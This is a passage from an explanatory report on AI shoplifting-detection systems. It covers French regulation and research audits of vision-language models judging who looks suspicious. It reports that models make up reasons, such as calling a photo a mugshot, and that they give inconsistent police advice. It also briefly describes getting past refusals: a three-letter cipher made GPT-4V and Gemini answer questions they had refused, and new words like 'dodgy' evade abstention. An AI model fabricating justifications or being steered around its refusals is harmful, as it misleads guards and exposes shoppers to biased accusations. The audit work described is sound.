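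Veesion doesn't appear to have published a false positive rate, a recall figure or a breakdown by group. The evidence in its favour comes mostly from customers. One shopkeeper told Euronews (2026) that annual losses of nearly €60,000 had fallen by roughly half, and a Paris pharmacist who pays €200 a month put her savings at €4,000 a year, which is €1,600 after the fee. Both may be right, but a stock count can't separate theft from error, and neither had a similar shop without the software to compare with.

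### The law in France

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, considers shops' use of these systems unlawful. CNIL's *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024) uses the term "augmented" for cameras whose software analyses images automatically, for example to detect objects or interpret movements. In July 2022, the regulator took the position that adding such software changes the nature of a camera system, so permission to film doesn't cover it and Parliament would have to pass a specific law. Midy (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi*, the committee report on a bill to legalise the practice, says 2,000 to 3,000 shops use such software anyway and concedes that the practice is "not totally authorised".

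Paul Midy, the deputy who sponsored the bill, argued that people can't avoid public streets but can always choose not to enter a shop. That argument is weak where the only pharmacy or supermarket nearby has the software. In *Walking through a store aisle does not mean I have consented* (Baqué, 2025), Nacera Bekhat, speaking for the CNIL, said that going down an aisle isn't agreement to data processing. Midy also thought a right to object would be impractical, and proposed a notice at the entrance instead.

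Jean-François Coulomme, a left-wing deputy, objected that the vendors keep their code, settings and training data secret, and that such systems target poor, homeless and non-white people wherever they are used. The complaint about secrecy is fair, and that secrecy also makes it impossible to confirm or refute the second claim for shop software.

France's National Assembly passed a bill on 16 February 2026 that would have allowed retailers to try video-analysis software until the end of 2027, solely to prevent theft (Sénat, *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'utilisation par les commerçants d'outils d'analyse*, 2026). A government decree would list the "predetermined events" that the software could report, so the definition of a suspicious gesture would be public and the same for every vendor. The software couldn't use face recognition or biometric data, and no alert could by itself justify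 a decision about a person. Developers would have to use representative data and guard against bias, but the bill didn't require them to publish error rates by group.

Two of the bill's clauses bear on the problems with labels. Shops would have to keep a register of what happened after each alert, which would let an inspector estimate precision for the first time. The bill also barred the use of footage from shops' cameras as training data. This would stop a model from learning guards' habits from their incident files, but it would also rule out the kind of continual retraining that Yao and colleagues tested and push developers back towards acted thefts, which make models look much better than they are.

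The bill's safeguards came from the law that allowed automated video analysis at the 2024 Olympics, which is an awkward model for shops. According to Midy, that trial covered eight events, such as abandoned objects, weapons and crowd surges, and none resembled a hand going into a coat. The official evaluation on the government site Vie publique found that performance varied greatly between operators and uses, and that missed events were hard to measure. When the Constitutional Council approved the Olympic law, one of the safeguards it cited was the exclusion of risks to property, which a law against shoplifting couldn't include.

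The Senate had not passed the bill by the summer. In July, *Amendement n° 844* (Midy, Marion and colleagues, 2026) added the same text to RIPOST, a broader public order bill. The Assembly adopted the amendment, but the joint committee of the two chambers removed it. La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against this kind of surveillance, reports in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) that the final law extends automated analysis in public places until 2030 but leaves out shops. The group adds that shops continue to install the software on a large scale, although both the CNIL and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, have found it illegal. The removed text included the duty to record what follows each alert.

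## Audits of vision and language models asked to judge suspicion

Outsiders can't measure how often Veesion's software flags the wrong person unless the company or a shop helps them. General vision-language models are easier to check because anyone can send them pictures and record the answers. Systems such as Paza leave the final decision to a model of this kind. Several research teams have asked these models who looks suspicious, criminal or dangerous. The teams used pictures of doorsteps, streets, faces and invented scenes rather than shop footage, so the results apply to shops only by analogy.

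### Two questions about 928 doorbell videos

Jain, Calacci and Wilson used 928 clips from Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024). Owners had posted the clips in 2019 on Neighbors, Ring's app for sharing footage with people nearby. The clips came from around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York, and each lasted less than a minute and showed one person. Paid annotators noted what the person did, whether it was night, and the person's sex and skin tone. By their labels, 39.4% of the clips showed a theft or an actual or attempted break-in. In the rest, someone waited at the door, left straight away or talked to the resident.

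The researchers gave up to ten frames from each clip to GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models in early 2024. They separately asked "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?", three times each per clip, for 2,784 answers per model to each question.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered that a crime was happening | 10 times | Never | 337 times |
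| Refused the police question | 2,246 times | Never | Never |
| Advised calling the police when the clip showed a crime | 38.9% | 57.9% | 46.6% |
| Advised calling the police when it did not | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

(GPT-4's percentages leave out its refusals.)

The models almost never reported a crime, yet Gemini and Claude advised calling the police for roughly two in five clips that didn't show one. The signal detection sensitivity of the police advice was about 0.9 for GPT-4, 0.5 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude, so Claude's advice was almost unrelated to whether the annotators had seen a crime. Advice to call isn't always a mistake when a clip shows no crime, because a resident might sensibly call the police before one happens.

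In one clip, a person stood at a door looking through some papers. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening, then advised calling the police because the person might be stealing mail. Jain and colleagues call this mismatch norm inconsistency. By contrast, the labellers in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment tended to accuse less when asked for a judgement, but they were not asked to recommend an action.

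The prompts' wording may have contributed to the accusations. Both prompts described the recording as showing "an unfamiliar person near someone's home", which is already a reason for some suspicion. The researchers didn't try a neutral description. A shop that tells a model to check a shopper for theft could make its answers more suspicious too.

### What moved the advice

Jain and colleagues then used linear regression to estimate how much each factor changed the chance of a "yes". The table gives these changes in percentage points for the police question, with "n.s." marking estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

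| Factor | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night, compared with day | +48 | +37 | +33 |
| Home break-in, compared with waiting at the door | +60 | +23 | +6 (n.s.) |
| Theft, compared with waiting at the door | +12 (n.s.) | +24 | −5 (n.s.) |
| Leaving at once, compared with waiting at the door | +6 (n.s.) | +32 | −16 |
| Dark skin, compared with light | −1 (n.s.) | −6 | +4 (n.s.) |
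| Only white residents in the area, compared with none | −31 | −16 | −9 (n.s.) |

Darkness raised the chance of a "yes" answer more than theft did in all three models. British camera operators also treated people as suspicious because of the time of day, but unlike the models, they knew the street. Gemini was more likely to advise calling the police about a visitor who left immediately, as many delivery drivers do, than about a thief.

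Skin tone had no consistent effect. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because developers have paid so much attention to skin-tone bias in computer vision. But GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to answer "yes" in whiter neighbourhoods. An increase from 20% to 80% in the share of white residents would lower the chance of a "yes" by about 19 percentage points for GPT-4 and 9 for Gemini. The prompts didn't mention the location, so the models must have responded to something in the frames, perhaps the type of house or the state of the street.

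The neighbourhood effect is less secure than it looks in the table. GPT-4's estimate comes from the 257 videos for which it gave at least one answer. Gemini advised calling the police for 47% of the clips from mostly white areas and 45% of the others, so its lower rate for white areas appears only after the adjustments. Among clips that showed a crime, Gemini advised calling the police more often in mostly white areas (64.7% against 51.8%). Residents also chose which clips to post, and people in different areas may post for different reasons.

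Together, the factors explained 37% of the variation in GPT-4's advice, 25% in Gemini's and 10% in Claude's. Jain and colleagues consider the rest arbitrary, but most of it isn't random, because the models seldom changed their answers when asked again about the same clip (0.8% of the time for GPT-4, 9.9% for Gemini and 5.4% for Claude). They were probably reacting to things the annotators hadn't recorded, such as clothing or objects. Some of those, such as a crowbar, could be fair evidence, while reacting to others could be stereotyping.

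The models also disagreed with each other. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different types of answer on 30.4% of the clips they could be compared on, Gemini and Claude on 65.4%, and GPT-4 and Claude on 76.8%. Claude's many vague answers account for some of the disagreement. Developers have since replaced all three models, so these percentages don't describe the models a shop would buy now.

### The same scene with a different person

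The doorbell videos showed different people doing different things, so the researchers had to separate the effects of person and activity statistically. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, instead used an image generator to make matched sets of four nearly identical pictures, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. Ten of the 50 scenes could be read as innocent or criminal. For example, a person opening a window could be the homeowner or a burglar.

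The researchers asked four research models, LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4, to choose between the two readings, and none showed a significant difference between Black and white people. But each model gave only 60 answers per group, three for each picture. Even if all the answers had been independent, a standard test on that many would miss a real difference between 50% and 70% about four times in ten.

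Differences appeared when the researchers asked the models to describe the pictures, write stories about them or speak as the person shown. In the set with an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models produced text linking the Black man with crime, and none did so for the white woman. One mPLUG-Owl description described her as feeling comfortable and professional in her orange suit. For a baseball bat and a ski mask, mPLUG-Owl added guns that weren't in the pictures, but only when the person was Black. In a contrary case, miniGPT-4 described only the white man in a ski mask as a criminal. Fraser and Kiritchenko found clear bias against Black men or women in three of the ten scenes and present these results as illustrations.

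A shop's vision-language model can both give a verdict and write the incident report, so a test of only its yes-or-no answers would miss a gun falsely mentioned in the report.

*VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split between direct questions and ordinary tasks in more widely used models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. The study used 700 real photographs and covered income, education, politics and religion, so its results concern stereotypes in general. The models did fairly well on direct questions but showed more bias when describing a person or filling in a form about one. Gemini's descriptions were among the most biased, particularly for Middle Eastern and Black people.

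Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested models derived from CLIP, which scores how well a picture fits a caption. They used captions in ten languages that paired the name of a group with "criminal" or "animal". In their tables, racial skew on the crime captions varied greatly by language. For NLLB-CLIP, it was 0.13 in Spanish and 17.27 in Finnish, where 1 would mean that one group's score was twice another's. The exact numbers deserve little trust, because the text gives 2.58 as this model's *gender* skew on crime in English, while a table lists 2.58 under race and 0.07 under gender. The results are still a good reason to test a system in the language a shop will use.

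### Asking a model to find the suspicious person

Some newer models can highlight whatever part of a picture a user describes. A guard could use one to search a camera view for "the man in the red coat" or "the suspicious person". *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, SteerViT, on grids of four faces. In the strongest test, the faces were synthetic and matched except for one trait, and each face appeared in every position.

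SteerViT picked the Black person 33 percentage points more often for "the suspicious person" than for "the person". It picked the Black person 9.2 points more often for crime words in general than for occupation words. On 1,026 real photographs of mixed groups, that gap was 2.6 points. The gap was probably larger in the grids of matched faces because they give a model little besides race to choose by.

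Four other models, including the general vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, showed almost no such gap on the same grids, with differences between −1.0 and +0.6 points. SteerViT adds small trained layers that let a text prompt steer an existing image model. All seven released versions had the bias, so the way SteerViT is built seems to matter. Azizi and colleagues traced the effect to the last two of these layers, since giving the crime prompt to those two alone reproduced 93% of the gap. The words "criminal" and "thief" never occurred in the training captions, so a developer who searched them for offensive content would have found nothing wrong.

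SteerViT also cannot answer "nobody", because its attention across the picture must always total 100%, even if the user asks for a pizza that isn't there. A guard who asked for the thief in a room of honest shoppers would always get someone. Azizi and colleagues retrained the added layers with an option to abstain, which reduced the gap between crime and occupation words from 9.2 points to 1.4. The new version refused 99.8% of the sensitive words it had seen in training but only 62% of new ones, so a guard might still get an answer by typing a new word such as "dodgy".

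### Judging a face alone

In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, real portraits of 1,505 adults and asked questions that can't be answered from a face. Nine questions concerned law and security, such as whether the person looked suspicious in a public place. The correct answer was "cannot tell" for eight of these and "no" for the ninth, which was about objects that might be mistaken for weapons.

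GPT-5.2 gave the expected answer to 86.4% of these questions, Qwen3-VL to 45.7% and Llama 3.2 Vision to 7.0%. The scoring counts both "yes" and "no, this person doesn't look suspicious" as errors, although only "yes" would cause problems for a shopper. A low score therefore shows that a model judges people by their faces, but it doesn't show how often the model calls them suspicious.

On the legal questions, the gap between the races with the highest and lowest rates of unfavourable answers averaged 2.1 percentage points across the eight models. A small gap can be a large ratio if such answers are rare. On the healthcare questions, InternVL3 gave unfavourable answers for 0.9% of Black faces and 0.1% of Asian ones, a ratio of nine. Given the number of faces and questions, that was about 19 answers for Black faces and one for Asian faces, so chance could have changed the ratio a lot. Khazaie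 and colleagues report no significance tests. They also didn't match the faces, so differences in expression, lighting or age could have created or hidden gaps.

### Written reports and calls

Shops could also have language models read incident reports and recommend what to do. In the closest test, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, took 20 real police reports of shoplifting and drug offences, changed the names and races of the people arrested, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 140,000 legal memos about them. The model recommended prosecution almost regardless of the facts, even when the prompt asked for a defence lawyer's view, when there was little evidence, or when the researchers had rewritten the report so that the police had plainly broken the law. The researchers had expected it to treat Black and white suspects differently, but found no stark difference.

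A model like this would pass a matched test on race but be useless to an innocent person of any race. The same could happen in a shop if a model recommended a ban after every report. GPT-3.5-Turbo is now very old, and Pulvino and colleagues suggest that newer models may notice names it overlooked, which could bring racial differences back.

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on invented emergency calls. The models gave each call a priority level from 1 (no police response) to 5 (most urgent). Each call had two versions. In the race tests, the caller described the suspect as a Black man in one version and gave no race in the other.

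Mentioning a Black man did not significantly change the priority of a call about a stolen bicycle, the case closest to shoplifting. It raised the priority by 0.12 of a level in English for an aggressive drunk outside a bar. For a caller followed home at night, it lowered the priority by 0.22 on average and by 0.5 with GPT-5.2. The models may be overcorrecting for a stereotype. If so, the harm falls on the frightened caller, and a count of harsh treatment of suspects would not include it.

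Religious cues had larger effects, also in both directions. When a man who abandoned a bag in the subway had a Muslim name or Islamic dress, the average priority rose by 0.39. When a man loitered by a monument with a backpack, the same kind of cue lowered the average by 0.23, mainly because the priority Claude assigned fell by 1.67 levels.

Almost all the differences came from ambiguous calls. The average size of the difference was 0.21 of a level for calls about matters such as loitering and unattended bags, and 0.015 for violence in progress, which every model put at the same level. This probably also applies to shops, where an explicit rule about what must have happened leaves less room for appearance to influence the judgment than a request to judge loitering does.

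These results come from comparing "Black man" with no description, so they can't separate the effect of race from the effect of giving any description. Each model judged each version 30 times, using ten slightly different wordings three times each, at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical. The 30 answers therefore carry less information than the statistical tests assume, and some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

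### When a model won't answer

GPT-4 refused four fifths of the police questions about the doorbell clips. Jain and colleagues left the refusals out, reasoning that users could easily get round them by rewording the prompt or asking again. This table shows how much the results depend on that choice:

| How to count GPT-4's refusals | "Call the police", clips with a crime | "Call the police", clips without |
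| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 38.9% | 11.9% |
| Count them as "no" | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Count them as "yes" | 90.7% | 80.6% |

The last row is unlikely to be right, but the data can't rule it out. The 11.9% covers only the clips GPT-4 gave a judgment on, and those may be easier or more innocent than the rest.

Vague answers cause a similar problem. Claude hedged on 44% of the police questions, and the researchers didn't count those answers as advice to call the police. If such answers triggered an alert, as they do in Paza, Claude would have flagged 86.5% of the clips with a crime and 90.0% of those without one. Gemini would have flagged 63.9% and 56.4%, respectively.

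Such a rule can reverse a finding about race. With other factors held constant, Gemini answered "yes" 6 points less often for dark-skinned people but gave an ambiguous answer 9 points more often. A system that sent alerts for both kinds of answer would therefore flag dark-skinned people about 3 points more often. That difference is small and may not be significant.

Refusals can also depend on who is in the picture. *VISTA* (2026) reports that Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of queries about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Four of the six models tested refused almost no queries. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), researchers asked an image-editing model to make people look innocent or criminal. When the person was Black, the model refused 79.3% of requests to make them look criminal and 17.3% of requests to make them look innocent.

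Suppose a shop's model would wrongly call 10% of honest shoppers suspicious in each of two groups, but refuses to answer in half of those cases for one group. A test that counts refusals as "not suspicious" will report false positive rates of 10% and 5%. If the shop's software sends the refused clips to a guard, both groups still get the same attention. If the software resubmits them with a different prompt, the result depends on the new prompt. Auditors therefore need to know what the shop does with a refusal before they can score it.

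Huang and colleagues counted refusals as unbiased, and GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 all refused their multiple-choice questions. When they rewrote the questions in a simple cipher that shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, GPT-4V and Gemini answered, and Gemini's answers to paired questions became much less consistent. Gemini's refusals had therefore concealed its judgement without making it fair.

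### Bias that a matched test can't detect

A matched test misses any bias that works through factors it holds constant. If Jain and colleagues had edited only the faces in their clips, the effect of neighbourhood would have been the same in both versions and cancelled out.

Suppose a chain has a bright branch, where a model wrongly flags 2% of honest shoppers, and a dim one with old cameras, where it flags 5%. Within each branch, the shopper's race doesn't affect the rate. But 80% of the chain's Black shoppers and 20% of its white shoppers use the dim branch. Across the chain, the model flags 4.4% of honest Black shoppers and 2.6% of honest white ones. A matched test in either branch would find no bias. Rite Aid's choice of which stores got face matching had a similar effect.

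Clothing can have the same effect. Test pictures usually show everyone in the same neutral clothes, so they won't reveal whether a model reacts to long robes, headscarves or worn-out shoes, which some groups wear much more often than others. A hooded top might also raise suspicion only when the wearer is a young Black man, and researchers would have to vary the clothes and the person together to find this out.

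The wording of a written report can carry bias. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that people may describe the same crime very differently depending on the race and sex of those involved, and that nobody knows how common this is in police reports. A guard might write that one teenager was "lurking" and another was "waiting". If a researcher swaps only the names, "lurking" stays in the report and the model gives the same answer twice. A better test would have several guards write up the same staged incident performed by different actors, then give the model all the reports.

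### What a store audit would need

A shop or regulator could avoid most of these problems by testing the whole system with four kinds of evidence.

In the acted clips, people of different races, ages and sexes would perform the same scripts in front of the shop's own cameras, in more than one branch. Some scripts would be thefts, but more would be honest acts that resemble theft, such as putting a phone in a coat, filling a canvas bag before paying, or comparing an old lip balm with a new one as Maya did. Each actor would repeat some scripts in different clothes. Each group should have many actors, or one person's unusual walk could look like a difference between groups. Twenty actors performing 15 honest scripts each would give 300 clips per group, slightly more than needed to detect a difference between error rates of 14% and 7% if the clips were independent. Clips of the same person aren't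 fully independent, so 30 actors performing ten scripts each would be better.

Editing software could change the person in a clip more cheaply, but it may change other things too. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, the software added mugshot backgrounds and police placards to the "criminal" faces, which made those images easy to tell apart from the "innocent" ones without looking at the face. An auditor could check for such side effects by also replacing each person with someone of the same race, age and sex, and seeing how often the model's verdict changes.

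Yao and colleagues did part of this with acted thefts but did not compare types of people. Fraser and Kiritchenko varied the person but used still pictures and only ten crime-related scenes.

A random sample of shoppers the system didn't flag could help estimate how many real thieves it misses, which acted clips can't do. Reviewers would watch these shoppers' full visits, mixed with some flagged visits, without knowing which were which. At the Peterborough theft rate and with Paza's error rates on its test clips, 1,000 unflagged shoppers would include about eight thieves. Chance alone could make that four or 14, so the sample would give only a rough estimate of recall, and a chain would have to pool data from its branches to compare groups. The covert observers of the 1980s followed random shoppers in much the same way, though not to test a machine.

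Staff would log each alert, including those they dismissed, along with what they did and what they found. If they stopped someone, they would also note whether the person had a receipt. The New Zealand supermarkets recorded whether staff confirmed each face-matching alert, so this is practical in a busy shop. Staff would need to record "unknown" when they let a person go, because people will otherwise read "no theft found" as "innocent" or "got away with it", depending on what they expect.

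**Separate scores for what the model saw and what it advised.** The auditor knows what happened in an acted clip, so the two can be marked independently. Take a clip in which a shopper puts her own phone in her coat:

| What the model reports | What it advises | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She put a phone in her coat | No alert | Nothing |
| She put a phone in her coat | Alert | The prompt or the threshold for alerts |
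| She put a lipstick in her coat | Alert | The model misread the frames |
| She put a lipstick in her coat | No alert | The model misread the frames and ignored its own rule |

A test that counts only alerts would treat the last case as a success. Prompts that list specific acts, like Paza's, make this scoring easier.

Jain and colleagues separated the facts from the question of whether to call the police, but their annotators could judge only the facts because there was no agreed answer on when to call. A shop can set its own rule by writing down when staff should ignore, watch or approach someone. The auditor should also check the model's reasons. *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a model that labelled an African man "Criminal" and justified the label by calling his photograph a mugshot, which it wasn't. A guard who read a reason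 like that without opening the clip couldn't tell that the model had made it up.

The auditor should include clips that nobody could judge, such as one where a shelf hides the shopper's hands, and give credit for "cannot tell". Khazaie and colleagues did this with faces. The scoring should also match the shop's real settings, so that if "cannot tell" sends an alert there, the audit counts it as one.

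The vendor may later change the model or the prompt. The three models in the doorbell study often gave different answers about the same clip, so a good result for one model is weak evidence of how its replacement will perform. Once the acted clips exist, rerunning them would cost little, about $18 for 3,000 clips at the price Yagersew paid.
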